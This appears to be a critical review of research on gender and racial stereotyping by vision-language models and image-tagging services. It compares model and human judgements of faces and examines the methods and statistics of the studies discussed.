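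Lighting, pose, clothing and background can mislead in the same way. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) argues that such differences are so common in standard image collections that removing them is largely infeasible.

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five open models on ordinary photographs of 5,010 faces. In this test, called GRAS, they asked about each of 100 traits in five wordings, such as "Is the person in the image honest?" and "Does the person look honest?" A model's bias score is the number of traits on which its answers differed significantly between groups in at least one wording, averaged over gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored between 98 and the maximum of 100.

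These scores are less alarming than they look. With so many photographs, even a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations between men and women is statistically significant. Each trait also has five chances to produce a significant result, so a model with no bias would still score between 5 and 23.

Some of the GRAS results also conflict. PaliGemma 2, a small Google model, scored Black faces above average on 86% of the positive traits and 26% of the negative ones. In a separate set of pictures graded by skin tone, it scored the three darkest groups above average on at least 82% of the negative traits and at most 28% of the positive ones. The two sets may differ in lighting or expression, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge they did not control. Their more useful finding is that the same model gave significantly different answers to different wordings of a question, so a test with only one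 wording can mislead.

*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller test with a similar weakness. It measured whether four versions of CLIP placed 150 statements about work and activities closer to 110 men's faces or 110 women's. The average gap was about twice that between random groups of the same faces. CLIP therefore responded to some difference between the two sets of pictures, but that difference could have been make-up or lighting. The direction of the bias is also unclear. The strongest individual associations were conventional, such as nurses with women and firefighters with men, yet the category averages linked domestic work with men and technical work with women. Several of those averages are probably wrong, because they lie outside their own confidence intervals.

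Finding out whether gender or race causes a difference in a model's answers requires pictures in which only the gender or race of the face changes. Ordinary photographs are still the right ones to use for predicting how a model will treat the pictures people post.

### How researchers make and check counterfactual faces

Researchers make counterfactual faces, which match as closely as possible in everything but gender or race. They either generate these faces from scratch or edit the faces in real photographs.

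Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used generated faces from a collection that Liang and colleagues had built. The image generator turns a list of random numbers into a face, and shifting those numbers in certain directions makes the face look older, for example, or more like a woman's. Liang and colleagues began with 100 random faces and made six versions of each, a man and a woman for each of three races (Asian, Black and white). They then varied each version in one respect at a time, adding nine ages, nine degrees of smiling, seven kinds of lighting and four poses. Including the unvaried picture, there are 30 pictures of each version and 18,000 in total.

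For each picture, nine people rated every attribute. Their ratings helped to show whether a change had worked and whether the face still looked like the same person. The changes worked about equally well in all six groups, but Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between the groups, which they did not correct.

For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations. They used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photo, one showing a man and one a woman from each of five racial groups. They told the editor to keep the clothes, pose, expression, approximate age, lighting and background the same.

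The resulting 480 pictures differed about six times as much inside the face as outside it. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample. The expression had changed in 12.1% of the pictures. Expression should matter most for the question of whom to approach in the street, but leaving these pictures out made little difference to the models' answers to it. The image editor could also have added stereotypes, for instance by making one group look more tired. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the study with other editors and found similar patterns.

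Even with these checks, such pictures differ in more than gender or race. The editor could alter hair where the new face needed it, and a generated woman may wear more make-up than the matching man. These experiments therefore measure the combined effect of everything that changes with the apparent gender or race. Changing the apparent race also changes the lightness of the skin, so the experiments cannot fully separate a model's response to race from its response to brightness.

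### Smiles, age and race in CLIP's scores

Hausladen and colleagues scored the 18,000 faces with one version of CLIP. They measured how much closer each face was to a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to "a photo of a person". They needed the neutral phrase because Asian women's faces were closer to it than other groups' were, and Black men's were farther from it. The adjectives came from psychological research on stereotypes and covered eight qualities, including warmth, competence and conservative beliefs.

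The researchers repeatedly picked two pictures that differed in only one respect and measured how much the scores changed. The effects of gender, race and age were comparable to those of expression, lighting and pose. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Replacing one person with another of the same gender and race changed them most. These comparisons depend on how much the pictures in the collection vary. Their expressions run from a frown to a smile, and a narrower range would have made smiling look less important.

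The least-smiling Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group, and the most-smiling had the highest. A researcher who used only unsmiling faces would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only smiling faces. With age, Black women's warmth scores fell until middle age and then rose, while white women's rose and then fell.

Extreme scores are not always unfavourable. Frowning Black women had the lowest scores on seven of the eight qualities, including progressive beliefs, conservative beliefs and a negative quality that covers dishonesty. This pattern is hard to read as a consistent stereotype. CLIP may instead place these faces farther from any phrase with an adjective.

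More smiling also lowered men's scores for that same negative quality, but raised the scores of Asian and Black women.

Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 38,744 photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from another collection, UTKFace. The groups overlapped much more, and the age pattern for Black women no longer appeared. The researchers think uncontrolled expressions, lighting and poses hid it. This is plausible if these differ systematically between groups, but random differences should mostly average out over so many photographs. The image generator could also have produced part of the pattern, although the generated faces resembled real ones on six overall measures. Another version of CLIP might give different results.

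### Income, education and safety

Chen and colleagues tested five chatbot-style models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2. In the first task, a model compared two versions of the same photograph and had to choose who probably had the higher income, who was better educated, or whom it would be more comfortable to ask for directions in the street. Each question involved 2,160 pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and discarded refusals and answers that changed with the order, which removed 19.2% of the comparisons.

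The table shows how often the favoured group won, averaged over all 45 pairings of the ten groups. A model with no preferences would score about 56% by chance.

| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

These effects on income are very large, since the two pictures differed in little except the face. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners, picking white men often and Black women rarely. They tended to choose women as the people to approach. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini favoured men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were more mixed.

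The wording of the task probably made these effects larger. The models were instructed to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if the answers reflected stereotypes. A model that follows this instruction shows that it has learned the stereotypes, but it might not apply them when asked for its own estimate. Chen and colleagues report, however, that the results were stable under other wordings.

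The second task is better evidence on this point because its instructions did not mention society or stereotypes. Each model saw one picture at a time and chose the person's salary from six brackets and their education from four levels. GPT-5, Gemini, Llama and Qwen all gave men higher salaries than women, and mostly gave white people higher salaries than other groups. DeepSeek often chose the same option whatever the picture, so its results are weak evidence about bias. On education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women, and Qwen favoured men. GPT-5 had favoured men on education in the paired comparisons, so which gender a model favours can depend on the format of the question.

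A man's face on a woman's body might look odd enough to affect a model's answer. Across all the pictures, men's estimated salaries were about 13% higher than women's. The gap was 11% when the new face matched the gender of the person in the original photograph and 15% when it did not. The mismatch may therefore exaggerate the effect, but it does not explain most of it.

In the third task, a model recommended a salary for a job applicant based on an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. Chen and colleagues combined every portrait with 50 biographies for its occupation, giving 24,000 cases. Changing the face could change the salary even when the biography was the same. Race made the most difference for chief executives, and some models recommended much lower salaries for those who were not white. In other occupations the gaps were smaller or reversed. Gender usually affected the salary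 less than race did.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's multiple-choice answers for the edited photographs with its answers for an existing collection of ordinary photographs. They measured how much the distribution of answers for each group differed from the distribution for everyone. For salary, this difference was about five times as large in the ordinary photographs as in the edited ones for Black people, and about twelve times as large for Middle Eastern people. For education, it was larger in the edited photographs for both groups. Ordinary photographs can thus exaggerate or hide the effect of a face. The measure also rises with chance variation, so part of the gap between the collections may come from the number of photographs in each.

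### Restaurants, neighbourhoods and a sports bar

One of these experiments asked models where a person lives, which is the closest any came to asking which bar or café the person goes to. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to create 50 everyday scenes, each in four versions with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They checked by eye that the versions were otherwise very similar and asked four open models from 2023 questions about them.

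Four models were asked whether the person in each of 20 neutral scenes, such as cooking or riding a bus, lived in "the inner city or the suburbs". All four said white people lived in the suburbs more often than Black people, and the difference was significant in some cases. Three of the models also described white people as wealthy more often. Differences in the answers about education and who was the boss were smaller and less consistent.

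The suburban answers violate equal treatment, but a model that had learned where Americans of different races live might give similar answers. Whether they count as biased therefore depends on the standard used. Americans also often use the phrase "inner city" with race in mind, so a model could link it to Black faces without having learned anything about where people live. Asking about named districts instead would help to show whether a model's answers reflect geography or the phrase's racial associations.

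When Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for stories instead, some models mentioned a neighbourhood unprompted. LLaVA invented a childhood in a low-income neighbourhood for a Black man pictured running, and successful parents in Los Angeles and a top private school for the white woman in the matching picture. In ten scenes that could look criminal, the models' answers to direct questions showed no significant racial difference, but some of their stories did. All four models used words related to crime in stories about a Black man in an orange prison jumpsuit, but none did for a white woman dressed the same way.

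A person's gender affected the models' answers about their role in a work scene. The models tended to identify a man standing in a restaurant as the manager and a woman as a server. One scene is weak evidence by itself, but across all 20 scenes, all four models linked men with male-dominated jobs significantly more often than they linked women with those jobs.

The results differ when models have to infer gender from occupation. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four open models faceless figures at work and made them guess each figure's gender. The models answered "male" for 98% to 100% of the waiters, although about 70% of American waiters are women, and for at least 88% of the hairdressers. A model can therefore associate women in restaurants with serving and still label a faceless server as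 male.

The models' internal activity did not always match these answers. For babysitters, it leaned towards words for women even when the answer was "male". Changing the clothes from blue to pink weakened the internal association with men, so clothing colour can act as a proxy for gender.

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, tested Google's search by image. They uploaded 24,100 photographs from UTKFace, each in its original form and cropped to the face. Some of the labels Google returned concerned location or ethnic heritage, and white men more often received labels about good character or high status. These were ordinary photographs, and the originals could include a background, so the results do not show that a face alone led to a location label.

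Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020), in *To “See” is to Stereotype*, came closest to testing a bar setting. They pasted 597 standard portraits onto eight backgrounds, including a sports bar. Everyone in the portraits wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. In December 2019, they sent the pictures to five commercial services that describe images with short tags, and counted how many people each service tagged as women or men. The table gives some results for two of the services.

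| Background | Clarifai: women | Clarifai: men | Amazon: women | Amazon: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 359 | 329 | 67 |
| Wedding dress shop | 370 | 115 | 9 | 46 |
| Mechanic's garage | 17 | 404 | 0 | 208 |
| Sports bar | 250 | 307 | 31 | 43 |

The portraits showed 307 women and 290 men. The remaining pictures received either no gender tags or equal numbers of tags for each gender. Clarifai's results for the dress shop and the garage fit a stereotype well, since it tagged the same faces as women in one place and men in the other. The sports bar results do not fit, because people recruited online had rated the bar as masculine, yet Clarifai tagged nearly twice as many women there as with no background. There was only one picture of each setting, so the colours or lighting of that picture could be responsible.

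The person's gender and race also affected how much the tags changed when Barlas and colleagues added a background. In all eight settings, Amazon's tags changed more for women than for men. In six of the eight, Clarifai's tags changed more for Black people than for at least one other group. Clarifai recognised the sports bar in every picture, regardless of the person's gender or race. Because the bar was visible, this doesn't show what Clarifai would have inferred about the setting from the faces alone.

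*Person, Human, Neither*, by Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, counted how often image-tagging services failed to give a portrait a tag like "person" or "human". Even on these plain portraits, Google's service gave no such tag to 94% of the women and 70% of the men. It made the most errors on Black women (91 out of 104), but its error rate was higher for Latina women (56 out of 56). The researchers nevertheless describe the error rates as highest for Black women. The portraits are of different people, whose hair and make-up may differ, so gender alone may not have caused the gap between women and men.

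## Given the same faces and the same question, who stereotypes more?

Models often change their answers when only the gender or race of a face changes, but people might change theirs more. To find out, researchers have to give both the same faces and the same question. Some of these comparisons have found more stereotyping in models, and others have found more in people. The most alarming result for a model depends heavily on how the researchers combined many answers into one score.

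### Choosing the higher earner

Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Picturing Perceptions*, showed pairs of faces to a nationally representative sample of 283 American adults and asked which person was more likely to have higher personal earnings. Each participant judged 64 pairs, with at most five seconds per pair, plus four pairs that served as attention checks. The faces were standard portraits, with neutral expressions, of men and women who had described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or white. Each of the eight gender and race groups appeared in 16 pairs. The researchers roughly matched the two faces in each pair for age, attractiveness, trustworthiness, dominance and brightness.

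They then gave GPT-5 the same pairs and the same question. To decide what counted as bias, they used official figures for the median weekly earnings of full-time workers in each group, which run from $880 for Latina women to $1,759 for Asian men. The expected rate at which a judge should choose a member of group i over a member of group j is

expected rate = earnings of i / (earnings of i + earnings of j)

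White men as a group earn $1,357 and white women $1,100, so a judge comparing the two should choose the man 1,357 / 2,457 = 55% of the time. A group's bias score is the share of its 16 pairs in which the judge chose it, minus the expected rate. A positive score means the judge overrated the group's earnings.

The table gives the scores for five groups. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows the most extreme score possible in that direction, whichever groups the faces were paired with.

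| Group | Median weekly earnings | People | GPT-5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino men | $1,005 | +0.407 | +1.042 | +0.64 |
| White men | $1,357 | +0.216 | +0.708 | +0.56 |
| White women | $1,100 | near 0 | −0.574 | −0.56 |
| Asian women | $1,363 | −0.428 | −0.883 | −0.61 |
| Black women | $942 | −0.394 | −0.087 | −0.52 |

People also underrated the earnings of Asian men (−0.396), the best-paid group. Favouring one's own group does not fully explain these errors. White men overrated white men's earnings, but white women judged white women's accurately, and Asian participants underrated those of Asian men and women. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all underrated Asian people's earnings and overrated Latino men's.

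GPT-5 leaned more towards men than people did. Khanna and colleagues conclude that it has "substantially stronger biases than humans" and that such models may amplify the stereotypes in their training data. But GPT-5's score for Black women is close to zero, and people underrated Black women by much more, although Khanna and colleagues write that GPT-5 severely underrated all groups of women.

### The majority of a hundred runs

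The researchers ran GPT-5 through the 64 pairs 100 times and kept only its majority answer for each pair. If it picked the man in 55 runs and the woman in 45, the pair counts as though it had always picked the man. They averaged the human answers instead, so if 55% of participants picked the man, the average reflects a lean of 55%.

This difference in scoring can make two identical judges look very unlike each other. Suppose both favour the man by 60 to 40 in 12 of 16 pairs, and the woman by 60 to 40 in the other four. Averaging a judge's answers gives men 55% of the choices, while taking the majority answer for each pair gives men 75%. The majority score is therefore five times as far from an even split.

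The majority rule removed most of the randomness in GPT-5's answers. This added consistency increases the measured use of gender, as it does when a formula replaces a judge. The time limit adds to the imbalance, because it applied to people but not to GPT-5. People who have five seconds to answer will sometimes press the wrong button or guess, and random answers pull their average towards 50%.

A fairer comparison would score each run of GPT-5 as one participant and then average the runs. Khanna and colleagues already have the 6,400 answers needed. They could also apply the majority rule to the 283 people.

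The direction of GPT-5's preference is more credible than its size. Taking the majority answer exaggerates a preference but seldom reverses it, and Chen and colleagues found the same preference for men as higher earners when they gave GPT-5 edited versions of the same photographs. Its scores for particular groups are less certain, because repeating the same 16 pairs a hundred times adds no new faces. If a model had no preference between groups and its majority answers depended only on quirks of the individual portraits, chance alone would typically shift the share of pairs a group won by about 0.12.

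### Scores outside the possible range

GPT-5's score of 1.042 for Latino men is impossible as the score is defined. A judge can choose a group at most 100% of the time, and the expected rate for Latino men is at least 36%, so the score cannot exceed 0.64. GPT-5's other three large scores are also beyond their limits. So is Asian participants' score of −0.958 for Black women, since the lowest possible score for that group is −0.52.

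The paper does not explain these figures. They may be on a log-odds scale, since the formula for the expected rate has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of analysing paired choices that statisticians usually fit on that scale. Log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, here the number of times a judge chose a group divided by the number of times the judge did not. They are zero for an even split and have no upper limit.

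This is only a guess, but it would make the human results more believable. Assuming each group appeared with the others about equally often, the expected rate is about 46% for Latino men and 44% for Black women. If the scores are read as defined, people chose Latino men 87% of the time and Black women 5% of the time. It would be surprising for 283 people making quick guesses about strangers to agree that closely. On the log-odds reading, people chose Latino men roughly 56% of the time and GPT-5 chose them roughly 71% of the time. That gap is no larger than the one between the two identical judges in the example above, so the majority rule could explain all of it.

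It is also odd that Latino men have the highest score from both judges, since they earn less than most of the other groups and are not commonly stereotyped as high earners. The choice of portraits may explain this. Two faces could differ by nearly one standard deviation in apparent age or dominance and still count as matched, so the Latino men in these 16 pairs may have looked slightly older or more dominant than the faces they were paired with. GPT-5 and the participants saw the same pairs, so such a difference would affect both. Repeating the test with other portraits, or with counterfactual faces, would show whether the result depends on the portraits used here.

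### Four standards for one pair

Even correctly calculated scores would depend on the benchmark. For a pair consisting of an Asian man and a Black woman, the formula gives an expected rate of 1,759 / (1,759 + 942), or 65.1%. This is the Asian man's share of the sum of the two medians, which generally differs from the chance that he earns more than she does.

That chance also depends on how much earnings vary within each group. Suppose the logarithm of earnings follows a normal curve in both groups, with the same standard deviation σ. The chance that a random member of group i earns more than a random member of group j is then

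P = Φ( ln(mᵢ/mⱼ) / (σ√2) )

- mᵢ and mⱼ are the two groups' median earnings.
- Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value.

With σ = 0.7, a reasonable figure for full-time workers, this is Φ(0.62 / 0.99) = Φ(0.63), or about 74%. The ratio of medians would be exactly right if earnings were exponentially distributed, but full-time wages don't fit that distribution, in which the most common earnings are close to zero.

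The question was who is "more likely" to earn more, so a judge who knew only the group statistics and wanted to be right would choose the Asian man every time, not 65% or 74% of the time. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 74% of the time should always bet on heads. The table compares four judges of such pairs, assuming that the people pictured are typical full-time workers.

| The judge's rule | Asian man chosen | Correct answers |
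|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the ratio of medians | 65% | 57% |
| Follow the chance that he earns more | 74% | 61% |
| Always give the likelier answer | 100% | 74% |

The last three judges are all biased if the benchmark is equal treatment, but if it is the ratio of medians, the most accurate of the four judges is the most biased. The same problem appears in an example Khanna and colleagues use to explain their approach. Women make up about 87% of registered nurses in the United States, so they say that someone who picks the woman as the likelier nurse 95% of the time is overestimating, even though the woman is the better guess every time.

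Over all eight groups, the formula gives lower bias scores to judges who guess. If each group is paired with every other equally often, a judge who chooses every group half the time has an average bias of only about 0.05, while a judge who knows the ranking of the medians and always gives the likelier answer has an average bias of about 0.24. The paper suggests that a model that ignores demographics entirely would have a high bias when measured against earnings data, but by the paper's own formula such a model would seem almost unbiased.

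The median earnings cover only full-time workers, but participants judged the personal earnings of anyone, including people who work part-time or not at all. Women are more likely than men to work part-time, so participants' tendency to judge men as earning more may partly be a sensible answer to the question they were asked.

Some of the choices count as errors whether the benchmark is equal treatment or the groups' actual earnings. Asian women earn more than six of the other groups, though not Asian men, and their median is almost the same as white men's. Yet people seem to have chosen them less than half the time, whether the scores are differences between rates or log-odds. GPT-5 made the same mistake. The result for Asian men is less clear. If the scores are log-odds, people chose Asian men about half the time, so they underrated them only by treating them much like everyone else.

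None of these benchmarks shows whether making such guesses is fair. The most accurate judge always ranks the Black woman below the Asian man, and would even if she were a surgeon.

### Attractiveness

By contrast, Grandas and colleagues compared attractiveness ratings and found that most of the gender and ethnic gaps were smaller in the chatbots' ratings than in people's. The chatbots included GPT-5.3, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.

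This comparison is more convincing than the one on earnings because the researchers averaged each chatbot's ratings of a face over several runs, and averaged people's ratings too, so a slight leaning on either side was not recorded as a certainty. But the photographs were of different men and women, so the comparison shows only that the chatbots responded less than people did to whatever distinguished the two sets of pictures, which may not be gender itself.

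OpenAI's models therefore appear to stereotype more than people in one study and less in another. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots to be polite about people's looks, but may have paid less attention to guesses about income. The results in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) fit this explanation. Language models tend to avoid openly endorsing stereotypes about race and gender, but those in the study readily chose which of two strangers looked more competent, or whose start-up deserved an investment. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were usually more biased in these choices than the older GPT-4o. The faces in these tests differed in features that make people look competent or trustworthy, rather than in race or gender.

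### Reading emotions in people's eyes

Judgements of emotion have the advantage of a correct answer that does not depend on group statistics. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) used a test in which people see only the area around someone's eyes and choose which of four words describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The original version has 36 photographs, all of white people, and is so widely used that GPT-4o could have seen it in training. The researchers therefore added a newer version with 37 photographs of white and non-white people, which appeared online only after the model's training data ended.

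In the study, 400 people took the newer test, and GPT-4o took it 200 times with the pictures upright and 200 times with them upside down. GPT-4o was more accurate than people on upright pictures but much less accurate on inverted ones, where it did worse than random guessing. It was also more accurate on pictures of white people's eyes than on those of non-white people's eyes, while people showed no significant difference. The human result is a useful control because it suggests that the non-white pictures were not simply harder.

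The gap is in accuracy and does not show that GPT-4o stereotyped anyone. A model that had seen few non-white faces in training might misread their expressions at random. Stereotyping would mean that its mistakes depended on the person's race, for instance if it often mistook worry for anger in Black people's eyes but not in white people's. Strachan and colleagues did not test for this but suggest it as a next step. They did find that GPT-4o's mistakes were far more consistent than people's. When shown a threatening look upside down, it tended to choose "scared", the mistake people made least often. If its mistakes about non-white faces are equally consistent, asking it again will not correct them.

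It is unclear how far the result applies beyond these photographs, because the analysis allowed for differences between people and between runs but not between pictures. With only 37 pictures, a few non-white faces that happen to confuse GPT-4o could produce the gap. Hundreds of runs would then make the gap look very reliable without showing that the model would have the same trouble with other non-white people. The human sample was also about two-thirds white. People were not entirely even-handed either, since white participants did somewhat better with white eyes than with non-white ones when the pictures were upside down.

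### How a small lean becomes a large one

Better experimental evidence that algorithms can amplify human bias comes from a simpler task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer for 65% of new groups.

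To find out why, the researchers trained the network on two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% marked "more sad". In the first, nearly all the answers were correct, and the network's bias stayed at three percentage points. In the second, the answers were random apart from the slight excess of "more sad", and the network gave that answer every time. When the faces don't help predict the answer, the network best matches the training data by always choosing the more common one. The same rule leads a judge who knows only group statistics to choose the Asian man in every pair.

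A model trained on people's guesses about bars could amplify their stereotypes. If raters called 53% of the bars with mostly female visitors romantic, and the model found no other useful cue, it would call all of them romantic. This amplification depends partly on the model having to give a single answer, since a model that gives scores could instead predict a 53% chance.

### Whether people adopt a model's bias

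Comparing people with models becomes harder if people learn from the models. In the second half of the same experiment, new participants judged groups of faces and saw the biased network's answer after each one. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, so they were not copying it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

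Part of the effect came from the network's answers, which were more biased than people's, and part from the participants' belief that they were dealing with an AI. Participants who thought the network was another person also became more biased, but less so. In a different task, judging the movement of dots, participants became more biased after working with a biased algorithm and more accurate after working with an accurate one. They reported that the biased algorithm influenced them less than the accurate one, but the measured influence was the same.

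Glickman and Sharot also tested a judgement about gender and race by asking participants which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Each trial showed a man and a woman from each of three groups (Asian, Black and white). Participants then looked at portraits of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. White men made up 85% of the generated managers, whereas men of any race make up only about 44% of financial managers in the United States.

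| Share of choices going to white men | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw abstract patterns instead | 28.4% | 27.3% |

Participants favoured white men from the start, choosing them about twice as often as the one in six expected by chance. The generator favoured white men far more strongly, but it was making pictures of managers rather than choosing one of six faces, so this does not show that people would stereotype less than the generator on the same question.

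The pictures made participants about seven percentage points more likely than the control group to choose white men. With 100 participants in total, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

It is less certain that the participants' beliefs changed. The researchers told them that an AI had generated the portraits of financial managers, then asked them again to pick out a financial manager. Some may have treated the portraits as evidence about who does the job, and others may have guessed what the experiment was about. The second test also came soon after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. An effect that fades within an hour would matter less, though seeing such pictures every day might sustain it.

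In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), participants rated four candidates and then saw further profiles with real faces, retouched versions of the same faces, or attractive AI-generated ones. The AI-generated faces had mixed effects on how participants judged the candidates whose profiles used them. Retouching made no significant difference to any of the three outcomes measured.
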